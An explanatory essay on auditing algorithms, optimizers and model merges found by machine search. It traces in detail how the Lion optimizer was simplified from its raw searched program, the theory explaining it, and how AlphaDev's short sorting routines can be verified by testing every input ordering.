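# Legibility of algorithms, optimizers and model merges found by machine search

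## What machine search delivers and what an audit has to establish

Machine search is an automated process that proposes many candidate designs, scores them and keeps the best. Its output, the component, can be an algorithm, a rule for training neural networks, or a new model computed from existing ones. A component may be a few lines of code or a file of numbers that nobody can read. This form matters because an audit has to start from whatever the search produces.

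Two searches for the same kind of part, an optimizer, show how much the results can differ. A neural network computes its output using a large set of numbers called weights, which training adjusts in many small steps. At each step, a program measures the loss, a single number for how badly the network does on a batch of examples. It also computes the gradient, which gives, for every weight, how steeply the loss would rise if that weight grew a little. The optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights.

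Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, searched over short programs and found Lion, an optimizer whose published version takes eight lines of code. Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *VeLO*, instead searched over the weights of a small neural network. That network is the optimizer, also called VeLO, and it turns gradients into weight changes. On the team's own benchmark of 83 tasks, VeLO trained faster than Adam, a standard hand-made optimizer, even after the team had tuned Adam's step size for each task. But a person can't tell what VeLO will do by reading its weights, and its designers warn that the loss may stall or rise for part of a training run before it ends up low.

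### The optimizer to beat

Both searches compete with a rule that people wrote. Ranganath (2026), in *Navigating LLM Valley*, a survey of optimizers for language models, calls AdamW the default baseline for new proposals. AdamW relies on momentum, a running average of past gradients in which older ones count for less and less. For each weight θ, with gradient $g_t$ at step $t$, it computes

$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\,g_t, \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\,g_t^2$$

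$$\hat m_t = \frac{m_t}{1-\beta_1^t}, \qquad \hat v_t = \frac{v_t}{1-\beta_2^t}$$

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta_t\left(\lambda\,\theta_t + \frac{\hat m_t}{\epsilon+\sqrt{\hat v_t}}\right)$$

Here $m_t$ is the momentum and $v_t$ is a running average of squared gradients. Both start at zero, so they are too small early on, and the versions with hats correct for this. The learning rate $\eta_t$ sets the size of the step, λ sets the weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly, and the small constant ε prevents division by zero. Common values are 0.9 for $\beta_1$ and 0.999 for $\beta_2$.

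A person can work out a good deal from these lines without running them. At the first step the corrected averages equal $g_1$ and $g_1^2$, so the fraction is +1 or −1 whatever the size of the gradient (ignoring ε). It stays there as long as the gradient does not change. If the gradient flips sign at every step, the momentum nearly cancels but the average of squares does not, and the weight's steps shrink to about a twentieth of their full size. The reader can also see that AdamW stores two extra numbers per weight, which Ranganath puts at about 8 gigabytes for a model with a billion weights. Lion stores only the momentum.

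### How the searches work

**Mutation and selection of programs.** Chen and colleagues wrote AdamW as a short list of assignment statements, each calling one of 45 common mathematical functions, and let it evolve. The search keeps a population of 1,000 programs, which all start as AdamW. In each cycle it draws two at random, copies the better one and mutates the copy by inserting a random statement, deleting a statement or changing an argument. The copy joins the population and the oldest program drops out. A program's score depends on how well it trains a small model, which takes at most twenty minutes on one Google TPU chip. Good programs are very rare in this search space, the set of designs the search can express. By the team's rough formula, ten statements with five variables and two arguments each allow some 3 × 10³⁰ programs, not counting the constants. When the team drew over two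 million programs at random, the best was still clearly worse than AdamW.

**Reinforcement learning over machine instructions.** In *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning*, Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues (2023) turned programming into a single-player game. Their system, AlphaDev, learns to play it by reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. Each move appends one processor instruction to the program. The game then runs the unfinished program on test inputs and rewards correct outputs and speed. A neural network suggests promising moves and predicts the eventual reward, and a tree search uses these predictions to look ahead. The game is hard because one wrong instruction can ruin the whole program. AlphaDev explored at most 12 million programs, while a search by random changes explored as many as 31 trillion. A standard C++ library has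 since adopted AlphaDev's routines for sorting short lists.

**A language model under an evaluator.** Random edits mostly break code. In *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (2023), Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues had a language model write the edits instead. In their system, FunSearch, a person supplies the evaluator (the program that scores each candidate) and usually a skeleton program with one function left to improve. FunSearch draws two earlier versions of that function from a database, favoring high scores and short code, and prompts the model for a better one. The evaluator then runs the new version. FunSearch discards code that crashes, takes too long or produces invalid output, and adds the rest to the database with its score. The language model does not change during the search, which takes on the order of a million samples.

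*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) extended the method from single functions to whole files of up to hundreds of lines. The system can use evaluators that run for hours, and it needs only thousands of samples. Google has rolled out one of its results, a formula that ranks machines for incoming jobs, across its data centres. Outsiders know less about the effort behind such results. In *Some comments on AlphaEvolve*, Davis (2025) asked the team to publish the number of attempts, the human hours, the computing used, and the mathematical problems on which the search had found nothing new. An auditor should ask for the same information, because a success on the first try is better evidence than a success after fifty changes of settings.

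**Meta-training of a network.** The search for VeLO changes the learned optimizer's own weights, ψ, whereas the other searches change code. Meta-training adds a small random change to ψ, lets the altered optimizer train a model from start to finish, and records the final loss. It does the same with the opposite change, then shifts ψ towards whichever change gave the lower loss, by an amount that grows with the difference. *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (2023), a later re-evaluation, describes this pairing of opposite changes as part of a standard evolutionary strategy. No one specifies what the optimizer should do with a gradient. Metz and colleagues repeated this process over a very wide range of training tasks, including image classifiers, language models and even other learned optimizers. Meta-training used about 4,000 TPU-months, roughly forty times the 3,000 TPU-days used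 for Lion, though the chips may not be comparable.

**Evolution of merge coefficients.** Here the search starts from finished models. Suppose two teams have fine-tuned the same base model, one for mathematics and one for medical questions. Subtract the base model's weights from a fine-tuned model's weights, and the difference is that model's task vector. A merge adds the task vectors back to the base in chosen proportions:

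$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_{\text{base}} + \sum_i \lambda_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_{\text{base}})$$

The search tries many lists of coefficients $\lambda_i$, sometimes with a separate coefficient for every layer or a choice of which layers to take from which model. It builds each merged model, scores it on test questions and generates the next lists from those that scored best. The winning merge recipe, meaning the source models, coefficients and layer choices, can fit on a page, while the merged model may have billions of weights.

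An unreadable search method can still produce a readable component. Neural networks guide AlphaDev and FunSearch, but both output code, which an auditor can examine without examining the networks. VeLO and merged models are themselves neural networks, so auditing them means examining a network.

### Readable, verified, explained

A component is readable if it consists of code or mathematics whose every step a trained person can follow, and opaque if it consists of learned numbers, as VeLO does. A component is verified once a proof or a complete check shows that it is correct, even if no one understands why it works. It is explained once a person can predict how it will behave on new cases and say why. Code can be readable without being explained, as a small invented case shows.

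Suppose a search has to find a quick test for whether a whole number n from 0 to 255 is divisible by 3. It returns this line, in which the percent sign stands for the remainder after division:

`(n * 171) % 256 <= 85`

Every step is simple arithmetic. For n = 6, the product is 1,026 and the remainder is 2, so the answer is yes. For n = 7, the remainder is 173, so the answer is no. A loop over all 256 inputs finds no mistakes, so the line is both readable and verified. But a reader still can't tell where 171 and 85 come from, or whether the line would work for larger numbers.

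The line works because 3 × 171 is 513, which leaves remainder 1 after division by 256, so multiplying by 171 undoes multiplying by 3. A multiple of three, 3k, becomes k, which is at most 85 because 3 × 85 is 255. These multiples take up every value from 0 to 85, and no two inputs share a remainder, so all other inputs land above 85. With this explanation, a person can predict results that nobody has tested. A test for divisibility by 5 needs the constants 205 and 51, and the original line fails at n = 256, where the remainder is 0 and the test wrongly returns yes.

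A component can also have some of these properties without the others. A small neural network that gets all 256 inputs right is verified, but it is neither readable nor explained. If an engineer uses the original line for numbers up to 1,000, the component is still readable and explained, but it is wrong.

This also happens in real cases. Romera-Paredes and colleagues say FunSearch's programs tend to be more interpretable than raw solutions, such as a list of vectors, which is a fairly weak standard. In *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem*, Herrmann and Pallez (2025) examined the rules FunSearch found for packing items into as few bins as possible and judged them human-readable but "largely opaque even to domain experts".

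Verification requires an exact definition of "correct". Sorting has one, but the goal of an optimizer, to "train networks well", is too vague to verify against, so nobody can fully verify Lion or AdamW, however readable they are. People can prove narrower properties and measure the rest.

### A test for "explained"

An auditor needs a test that an explanation could fail, because whether someone has explained a component can easily become a matter of taste. Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016), in *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability*, proposed that a method is interpretable "if a user can correctly and efficiently predict the method's ...". They tested this with four people, who had to assign a new animal picture to one of six groups. Participants got 87.5% right when shown a selection of typical and untypical examples, against 56% with a large set of unselected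 images. They were fastest with the typical examples alone, at about a minute per question, but got only 75% right. An audit therefore has to score accuracy and speed separately and settle how much of each is enough. Jitkrittum (2017), in journal-club slides with the same title, raised the tiny number of subjects as an issue. The data have held up less well than the definition, which later work still uses as a starting point.

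*Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning* (2024) objects that the definition leaves open which tools the user may use. If any tool is allowed, every network passes because the user can run a second copy of it, while most of modern science fails if none is allowed. The sensible solution for an audit is to fix the allowed tools beforehand. It seems fair to allow pencil, paper and the written explanation, but not running the component or a copy of it.

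The auditor also has to specify what the user should predict. Anyone can work out one answer of the divisibility line, or one AdamW step for one weight, by following the instructions, so these tasks test little more than reading. An optimizer makes thousands of updates to millions of weights, and its users want to know, for example, whether training will still succeed with smaller batches or ten times the learning rate. *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (2026) defines prediction more exactly, in a way that covers such questions. A person receives the input translated into human terms and predicts the result from a mental model. The person can predict the model if this result matches the real model's output, also translated into human terms. For an optimizer, the translated input might be "small, noisy batches" and the translated output "the loss stops falling".

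### The cases

In the table, "measured" means that people tested the component on many cases but did not check it completely, and "open" means that the search itself left the question unanswered.

| Component | What the search varied | Form of the result | Readable? | Verified? | Explained? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lion, by Chen and colleagues | Programs of mathematical functions | Short program | Yes | Measured | In part |
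| AlphaDev's short sorts, by Mankowitz and colleagues | Processor instructions | Assembly code | Yes | Yes | In part |
| FunSearch's large point sets with no three in a line, by Romera-Paredes and colleagues | One Python function | Program that builds the set | Yes | Yes | In part |
| FunSearch's bin-packing rules, by the same team | One Python function | Python function | Yes | Measured | In part, later, by Herrmann and Pallez |
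| AlphaEvolve's job-ranking formula, by Novikov and colleagues | Program code | Seven-line function | Yes | Valid by construction, gain measured | Open |
| AlphaEvolve's 48-multiplication product of 4×4 matrices, by the same team | Code of a numerical search | Exact coefficients | As a formula | Yes | Open |
| VeLO, by Metz and colleagues | Weights of a small network | File of weights | No | Measured | Open |
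| Merged models, by various teams | Coefficients and layer choices | Recipe, and weights computed from it | Recipe only | Measured | Open |

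## Simplifying a raw program: the Lion optimizer

The search run by Chen and colleagues produced a raw program, meaning the code as the search leaves it, with 21 statements that include a tangent, a hyperbolic cosine and a variable minus itself. Software and people then cut this program down to Lion's published rule, which is a few lines long and is the version users now download. An auditor has to check each cut, because some leave the program's behaviour exactly as it was and others produce a different optimizer.

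### The search behind the program

One run of the search used 100 TPU chips for about 72 hours, or about 300 chip-days, and generated 200,000 to 300,000 programs. The team started five runs from AdamW and then searched again from the best program found so far. The reported total of roughly 3,000 TPU V2 days would be enough for ten runs.

Mutations can also change the constants in a program, either by drawing a new value at random or by multiplying the old one by a random factor, often between a half and two. To test whether the gain came only from tuning AdamW's constants, the team ran a version of the search that could change only constants and gave it four times the compute. It ended clearly behind the full search, so the new structure of the programs accounts for at least part of the gain, though only on the small tasks that the search used for scoring.

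### Redundant statements

By the end of a run, about 70% of the statements in the programs were redundant, meaning they had no effect on the output. They are useful to the search because each mutation changes only one statement, while an improvement may require both a new quantity and a statement that uses it. The search can insert `x = sign(m)`, which has no effect until another statement reads `x`. Many mutations later, it may alter an argument elsewhere so that the update uses `x`. If the search deleted redundant statements as soon as they appeared, both changes would have to happen at once.

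Redundant statements also waste compute and hide the parts that work. Chen and colleagues handle them with abstract execution, which runs a program on simple stand-ins instead of real data. It takes almost no compute and has three uses.

Abstract execution uses types and array shapes in place of actual values to catch statements that cannot run. A typed language would rule out many of them from the start. The search then keeps mutating until it has a valid program. In early experiments without this filter, the search produced so many invalid programs that it made no progress.

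To avoid scoring the same program twice, abstract execution gives every input and function its own number and combines these into a fingerprint of the whole calculation. Two programs that differ only in variable names or idle statements get the same fingerprint, so the search can look up the old score. About 89% of lookups succeeded by the end of a run, so each run trained models for only 20,000 to 30,000 programs. Because the fingerprint depends on the sequence of functions, it doesn't show when two different formulas are algebraically equal, and people still had to work that out themselves.

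Abstract execution finds redundant statements by replacing every value with the set of statements it depends on. Each input starts with an empty set. The result of each statement gets the combined sets of its arguments, plus the statement itself. When execution ends, the software deletes every statement that is not in the sets attached to the program's outputs.

This procedure removes 8 of the 21 statements in Lion's raw program. One of them is `v968 = v - v`, which always gives zero and is never used. Another sets the learning rate to a cosine at the end of the program, after the learning rate's last use. The deletions don't change the program's output, and a reader can confirm this by hand in minutes.

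### From the raw program to the published rule

Thirteen statements remain. Leaving aside one of them, a hyperbolic cosine, they amount to the following, where $s_t$ is the value of the learning-rate schedule at step $t$:

$$\tilde g_t = \arcsin(\mathrm{clip}(g_t, s_t)), \qquad c_t = 0.9\,v_{t-1} + 0.1\,\tilde g_t$$

$$v_t = 1.1091\,c_t - 0.1091\,\tilde g_t$$

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - 0.000217\,s_t\left(\frac{c_t}{\sqrt{c_t^2}} + 0.46\,\theta_t\right)$$

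The function clip shrinks the whole gradient, where necessary, until its overall length is at most $s_t$. The variable $v$ works as momentum here, although it had a different job in AdamW. The published rule is shorter:

$$c_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\,g_t, \qquad \theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta_t\big(\mathrm{sign}(c_t) + \lambda\theta_t\big)$$

$$m_t = \beta_2 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\,g_t$$

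The defaults are 0.9 for $\beta_1$ and 0.99 for $\beta_2$. Apart from the weight decay, every weight moves up or down by the same amount, $\eta_t$.

Near its end, the raw program stores the hyperbolic cosine of the update, `cosh(update)`, in the variable `m`. The automatic check keeps this statement because `m` is one of the program's three outputs. But at the next training step the program overwrites `m` before any working statement reads it, so the cosine never affects the weights. A person has to find this by reading across two steps, because the automatic check covers only one training step at a time. Deleting the cosine leaves the weights unchanged and frees memory, since the optimizer then stores only the momentum. In one of the team's image-model runs, AdamW needed at least 16 TPU V4 chips and Lion needed 8.

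Chen and colleagues also print an intermediate version with 12 statements and describe it as the raw program without its redundancies. It also rearranges the program slightly, multiplying by the learning rate once at the end instead of in two places. This changes the input to the cosine, so the two versions store different values in `m`, which is harmless only because nothing uses `m`.

The team removed the arcsine and the clipping because quality did not drop without them on the tasks they tried, which proves nothing about other tasks. There is also a good argument for removing the arcsine. Clipping keeps its inputs small, and the arcsine of a small number is almost the number itself (for 0.1 it is 0.1002). But the arcsine is undefined for inputs above 1, so deleting only the clipping leaves a program that can fail on the first large gradient.

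Clipping can change the direction in which a weight moves. Suppose the momentum for some weight is 0.01 and one faulty batch produces a gradient of length 50, in which the component for that weight is −1. Without clipping, $c$ is 0.9 × 0.01 − 0.1 × 1 = −0.091, and the weight reverses direction. With the length clipped to 1, the component becomes −0.02, $c$ is +0.007, and the weight keeps moving in the same direction. An auditor should therefore retest the shortened rule on data with occasional extreme batches. Ranganath lists gradient clipping among the techniques usually used with AdamW in language-model training, so many users probably add it back.

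Three statements in the raw program square $c$, take the square root, and divide $c$ by the result. This gives $c/|c|$, which is +1 or −1, so a single sign function can replace them. The replacement is exact unless $c$ is zero or so small that its square rounds to zero. The simplified program is better when $c$ is zero, because the sign function gives 0, while the raw program divides zero by zero and produces an invalid number. This can happen with the weights for a word that has not yet appeared in training, since they have had no gradient.

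**The momentum.** The raw program updates its momentum with two calls to an interpolation function, interp(x, y, a) = (1−a)x + ay. Write $a$ for the constant in the first call and $b$ for the one in the second. Substituting the first into the second gives

$$v_t = (1-b)\,g_t + b\,\big[(1-a)\,g_t + a\,v_{t-1}\big] = (1-ab)\,g_t + ab\,v_{t-1}$$

so the two calls equal one running average with decay $ab$. Chen and colleagues describe the constants as about 0.9 and about 1.1, and 0.9 × 1.1 is 0.99, the published $\beta_2$. But the intermediate version prints 0.899 and 1.109, whose product is about 0.997. The 0.899 is itself a cut-off version of 0.89999998 in the raw program, where the second constant is 1.109133 and the product is 0.9982.

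Rounding the decay from 0.9982 to 0.99 changed it by less than 1%, but this changed the optimizer considerably because the gap between the decay and 1 determines how many steps the average effectively covers. That number fell from about 560 to about 100. In the raw program, the current gradient counts about 62 times as much as the previous one in setting the update direction. In the published rule, it counts about 11 times as much.

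This does not count against Lion itself. The settings the team lists for its experiments give Lion a $\beta_2$ of 0.99 or 0.98, so the published results were obtained with the published rule. The search scores came from the raw program and should not be treated as results for Lion. The team's tests also show that the coefficients matter. When they used a single coefficient for both jobs, a vision model's accuracy on the ImageNet dataset fell from 80.77% to 79.90% with 0.99 and to 79.54% with 0.9, both below AdamW's 80.12%.

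| Change to the raw program | Same behaviour? | What an auditor should do |
|---|---|---|
| Delete 8 redundant statements | Yes | Repeat the dependency check |
| Multiply by the learning rate once, at the end | Yes, up to rounding | Check the algebra |
| Delete the hyperbolic cosine | Yes | Confirm that no later step reads its result |
| Delete the arcsine and the clipping | No | Retest, with extreme batches included |
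| Replace three statements with a sign | Yes, except at or very near zero | Test weights that have no gradient |
| Merge two averages into one | Yes, if the decay is 0.9982 | Check the algebra |
| Set the decay to 0.99 | No | Retest |
| Turn step size and weight decay into settings | Only if the user keeps the old values | Retune for each task |

### Selecting programs that work at full size

A program can also fail because it suits only the tasks the search scored it on. The vision task in Lion's search was to train a three-layer model on a tenth of ImageNet, with images of 64 by 64 pixels. The models the team cared about could take more than 10,000 times as much compute, with days of training on 512 newer chips.

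Chen and colleagues therefore followed the search with a second measurement, on a task about 500 times larger than the one used for scoring. At some point in a run, the result on the large task began to get worse while the score on the small task kept rising. They call this meta-overfitting. The program overfits to the small training tasks, as a network can overfit to its training examples. Of two runs shown in detail, one began to meta-overfit after about 15% of the search and the other after about 90%. Across 50 runs, half began to meta-overfit early. Those that began later tended to produce programs that worked better on the large task, so an auditor can use the starting point to help judge the quality of a run.

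To choose among promising programs, the team used funnel selection. Candidates that do well on the small task go on to one about ten times larger, those that beat the baseline there go on to a task 100 times larger, and so on. This saves computing because most candidates are eliminated on the smaller tasks. But it also rejects programs that are poor at small scale and excellent at large scale, as well as programs that need large batches to work at all, a drawback the team says little about. Both proxy tasks used batches of 64 examples. Lion passed, and in a later test it did best with batches of 4,096, while AdamW did best with 256.

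The team simplified programs after selection, both to make them readable and because they expected simpler programs to work on more tasks. They call this expectation an intuition and do not test it separately, and whether symbolic rules generalise better is still disputed. The intuition is plausible for statements like the clipping threshold, whose value might suit only the small tasks. Simplification also requires judgement, because the team deleted statements that made little difference and had to decide how small a difference to ignore. Chen and colleagues note that they could automate this step by continuing the evolution with insertions switched off, but they still list manual intervention among the limits of their method.

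What the search finds also depends on the task, in ways that are not visible in the final program. With less training data, the search more often found programs with stronger regularisation, such as one that scales the weight decay by how well the gradient and the weights align. When the team stopped the search early, it mostly found variants of AdamW, including close relatives of two optimizers people had already invented.

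### An explanation from theory

When Lion was published, nobody could explain why it worked. Chen and colleagues suggested that the sign function adds noise, which steers training towards flat regions, where small changes to the weights hardly raise the loss. As evidence, they reported that a vision model trained with Lion had a higher training loss than when trained with AdamW (0.75 against 0.61) but was more accurate on new images (77.44% against 75.48%). After they added random noise to the trained weights, the loss was 1.37 with Lion and 3.74 with AdamW. These results fit the suggestion, but they come from a single model and do not let anyone calculate the effect of changing the settings.

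A different group, at the University of Texas at Austin, found a much sharper account within the year. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Lion Secretly Solves Constrained Optimization*, showed that Lion minimises the loss under a limit on the size of every weight:

$$\min_\theta f(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |\theta_i| \le \frac{1}{\lambda} \text{ for every weight } i$$

Here $f$ is the loss and λ is the weight decay. Nobody had put such a limit into the search. It follows from the published rule after a small rearrangement:

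$$\theta_{t+1} = (1-\eta\lambda)\,\theta_t + \eta\lambda\left(-\frac{\mathrm{sign}(c_t)}{\lambda}\right)$$

The expression in the large brackets is either +1/λ or −1/λ. Each new weight is therefore a weighted average of the old weight and one of these two limits (as long as ηλ is below 1). An average of two numbers inside the limits is also inside them, so a weight that has entered the permitted range cannot leave it. If a weight starts outside, its excess shrinks at every step, as a short recursion in *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) makes explicit:

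$$|\theta_{t+1}| - \frac{1}{\lambda} \le (1-\eta\lambda)\left(|\theta_t| - \frac{1}{\lambda}\right)$$

A user can work out the consequences before training. For one vision model, Lion's designers used a learning rate of 0.0001 and a weight decay of 10. The limit is then 0.1, and at that learning rate any excess halves about every 700 steps. For their largest language model, they used the same learning rate and a weight decay of 0.01. The limit is then 100, which is probably so far above any weight in the model that it has no effect.

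The harder part is to prove that Lion also lowers the loss once the weights are inside the range. The loss itself can't serve as a measure of progress, because an optimizer with momentum may overshoot and raise it for a while. A ball that rolls with friction can go uphill too, but the sum of its height and its energy of motion only falls. Mathematicians call a quantity that can only fall a Lyapunov function. For Lion, inside the permitted range, Chen, Liu and colleagues found one of this form, written here with the sign convention used above for momentum:

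$$H = \alpha f(\theta) + c\sum_i \big(|m_i| + \lambda\,\theta_i m_i\big)$$

The constant $\alpha$ is positive and $c$ is not negative. No term of the sum can be negative, because λθᵢ lies between −1 and 1. When the momentum is zero, the sum vanishes and only the loss remains. If $H$ falls until it can fall no further, training ends where the gradient is zero or where a weight is at its limit and the gradient pushes it outwards. The team found the proof by working backwards from two inequalities "with some guesswork". The proof given here assumes exact gradients and infinitely small steps. The paper also treats finite steps, where each weight keeps jumping by about η under a fixed learning rate, even near the best solution.

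Their experiments agree with the theory. In a small image classifier trained with a weight decay of 10, all weights were within 0.1 of zero after about 200 steps, whereas they kept growing without weight decay. The theory also predicts that weight decay should not raise the final training loss until the limit excludes the best solution. The team tested this on the loss $(x_1 - 1.5)^2 + x_2^2$. Its minimum lies at $x_1 = 1.5$, so the limit excludes it when λ exceeds 1/1.5, or about 0.67. At λ = 1.5, the best permitted value of $x_1$ is 0.67, and the loss there is 0.69 instead of zero. In the team's plot, the loss starts to rise at about λ = 0.6. The image classifier showed the same pattern, with a threshold near 0.56.

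This counts as an explanation for the purposes of an audit, because a person with pencil and paper can predict the largest weight and roughly what more weight decay will do. But the theory explains Lion only partly. It does not predict how accurate a network will be on new data or explain why Lion benefits from large batches, two of the things users most want to know.

### Other optimizers from the same theory

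The proof depends little on the sign function. The sign is the slope of the absolute value, and Chen, Liu and colleagues show that the slope of any other convex (bowl-shaped) function K can replace it, giving a family of optimizers they call Lion-K. Each choice of K corresponds to a limit or penalty on the weights. For example, if the optimizer ignores momentum entries below a threshold and takes the sign of the rest, it adds a penalty on the sum of the weights' absolute values, which tends to push weights to exactly zero. Several older methods also belong to the family, including two standard forms of momentum.

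A designer can therefore choose the property that the weights should have and derive the update from it. *Cautious Weight Decay* (2025) similarly changes the weight decay, applying it to a weight only if the momentum is not already pushing that weight away from zero. The Lyapunov function for the changed rule no longer contains the term that enforces the limit, so the optimizer optimizes the original loss.

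The most important member of the family is Muon, which people designed by hand. Muon treats the weights of a layer as a matrix, which stretches its input by different factors in different directions. These factors are its singular values. While Lion turns every entry of the momentum into +1 or −1, Muon keeps the directions of the momentum matrix and sets all its singular values to approximately 1. *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints* (Chen, Li and Liu, 2025) showed that Muon is Lion-K with K equal to the sum of the singular values, so the theory developed to explain Lion also applies to Muon. It implies that Muon with weight decay λ keeps the largest singular value of each weight matrix at or below 1/λ, so no input can grow by more than that factor as it passes through the matrix.

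*LionMuon* (2026) alternates a Muon step with a series of Lion steps. Its convergence proof treats each step as a move within the range that the weight decay sets.

### What the convergence rates cover

*Convergence Rate Analysis of LION* (2024) proves that when Lion trains a network with $d$ weights, the size of the gradient, summed over all weights, falls at least as fast as $\sqrt{d}/T^{1/4}$ after $T$ steps, up to a constant. Halving this bound takes 16 times as many steps. Plain gradient descent has the same rate, so the result shows an auditor that Lion is sound but gives no reason to prefer it.

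The result also holds only for very small weight decay, with ηλ at most 1/(2T). Under this condition no weight ever reaches the limit of 1/λ, and the proof does not use the feature that makes Lion unusual. Lion's designers trained their largest language model for about 100,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.0001. Its weight decay was 0.01, within the limit of 0.05 that the condition sets for that run. They also trained a vision model for roughly 90,000 steps with a weight decay of 10, which is about 180 times the permitted value.

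Later proofs remove some of the other assumptions. *Convergence Analysis of the Lion Optimizer in Centralized and Distributed Settings* (2025) drops the requirement that the loss grow without limit as the weights grow, but requires every weight to start no larger than the learning rate, far smaller than weights usually start. *Sign-Based Optimizers Are Effective Under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) covers training where rare batches produce enormous gradients, which is closer to how language models train. It also relaxes the condition on weight decay, but for long runs the permitted value rises by only about 39%, so the weight decay in the vision runs is still far above the limit.

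For Muon with weight decay, Chen, Li and Liu prove a rate that does take the limit into account. Their measure of distance from a solution falls as $1/\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ steps until it reaches a floor set by gradient noise. Larger batches lower that floor.

### Lion's standing in 2025 and 2026

Lion's designers reported limits to its advantage. On ImageNet, it beat AdamW by 1.96 percentage points for one vision transformer, but by only 0.65 when the training pictures were heavily altered to prevent overfitting. For ResNet-50, an older type of image network, the difference was 0.11 points. On smaller language datasets, Lion reached the same quality up to twice as fast. But when the team trained models of up to 7.5 billion weights on 300 billion tokens (word pieces), the models trained with Lion predicted text only as well as those trained with the optimizer Adafactor, although they did better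 on average in tests of language tasks. The team considers text prediction the more reliable measure. It also expects no benefit from Lion for batches below 64. Google nevertheless used Lion in production, for a model that predicts clicks on search ads.

Later reviews treat Lion as an established alternative, not the new default. *Development of Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) credits it with low memory use but warns that the jumps of the sign function can cause convergence problems in some models. The RLion variant replaces the sign function with a smooth arctangent for this reason. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) includes Lion among a dozen optimizers, with separately tuned coefficients, on models of up to 720 million weights. Ranganath cautions that the reported gains of new optimizers may shrink once the baseline is tuned as carefully or the models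 get larger. This caution applies to Lion too, since most of the evidence in its favour comes from the team that found it.

Muon is now the main challenger to AdamW. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls it the first serious one and lists GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 among the large models trained with it. It is still unsettled which optimizer is better. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) compares the two on two language models and two vision transformers. Muon had the lower test loss in all 20 paired runs with equal data, but AdamW was ahead on language when measured by training time, because the Muon step took more than half of that time. Poor tuning also hurt Muon more. With one randomly chosen setting, the expected shortfall was 13.66% for Muon and 7.52% for AdamW. The comparison does not include Lion.

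## Proving a result correct without understanding it

Sorting a list and multiplying two matrices are exactly defined tasks, unlike training a network well. An auditor can therefore verify a component that does either task before anyone has explained how it works, as long as a finite check covers all inputs. The auditor then has to examine the check and determine which claims it does and doesn't settle.

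### AlphaDev's three-element sort

Sorting libraries split long lists into short pieces and sort these with small fixed routines, which therefore run very often. Programmers usually build such a routine from a sorting network, a fixed series of comparators that each put the smaller of two values first. For three values A, B and C, one network compares B with C, then A with the larger of those, and finally the two remaining values. This takes 18 processor instructions, and Mankowitz and colleagues report that AlphaDev's version takes 17.

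Here is one of the routines they print, with names in place of the processor's registers. Each "if" refers to the most recent comparison.

```
 1  mid = B
 2  lo = C
 3  hi = C
 4  compare hi with mid
 5  if hi was at least mid:   lo = mid
 6  if hi was smaller:        hi = mid
 7  mid = hi
 8  a = A
 9  compare mid with a
10  if mid was at least a:    mid = a
11  if mid was smaller:       hi = a
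12  third place = hi
13  compare a with lo
14  if a was at most lo:      mid = lo
15  if a was larger:          a = lo
16  second place = mid
17  first place = a
```

After line 6, `lo` and `hi` contain the smaller and the larger of B and C. After line 11, `hi` contains the largest of all three values, and `mid` contains the smaller of A and the old `hi`. An ordinary network would now compare `mid` with `lo`. It would first need to copy `mid` with an eighteenth instruction, `a = mid`, because the comparator outputs both the smaller and the larger value. AlphaDev's routine omits this copy and uses the original A, which is still in `a`.

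Without the copy, first place receives the smaller of A and `lo` instead of the smallest of A, `lo` and the old `hi`. The result is the same because `lo` is never larger than the old `hi`. Mankowitz and colleagues call this omission the swap move. It is safe only after a comparator has ordered B and C. On the unsorted values 3, 2, 1, the shortened step alone would return 2, 2, 3 and lose the 1.

The copy move works in a similar way, on four values in the middle of a sorting network for eight. The standard comparators compute the second output as the larger of B and min(A, C, D). At that point in the network, D is never smaller than min(A, C), so the routine can leave D out and save an instruction. Without that guarantee, values such as A = 3, B = 2, C = 4 and D = 1 would make the second output 3 instead of 2, and the result would contain 3 twice and omit 2.

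Both moves delete work that earlier comparisons have made unnecessary, and a person who knows this can look for the same saving in other networks. People worked this out after the search, which required only a check that the output was right.

| Number of values | AlphaDev's instructions | Human benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 3 | 17 | 18 |
| Exactly 4 | 28 | 28 |
| Exactly 5 | 42 | 46 |
| Up to 3 | 21 | 33 |
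| Up to 4 | 37 | 66 |
| Up to 5 | 63 | 115 |

The routines that sort "up to" a given number of values first have to check the list's length. The human benchmark then calls a separate sorting network for each length. For lists of three or four values, AlphaDev's routine sorts the first three and then, if there is a fourth, moves it into position with a simplified step.

### Testing every ordering

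The three-element routine only copies, compares and moves values, so what it does depends only on the results of the comparisons, which depend only on the order of the inputs. The lists 3, 1, 2 and 900, −5, 40 have the same order, so the routine moves their values in the same way, and if it sorts one it also sorts the other. Testing the routine once on each possible ordering is therefore enough to prove it correct for all inputs.

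Three values have 13 orderings: six in which all values differ, six in which exactly two are equal, and one in which all three are equal. The tests must include the orderings with ties. For example, a faulty routine might fill a register with B if B is smaller and with C if C is smaller. It can pass all six tests without ties, but it leaves the register unchanged when B equals C.

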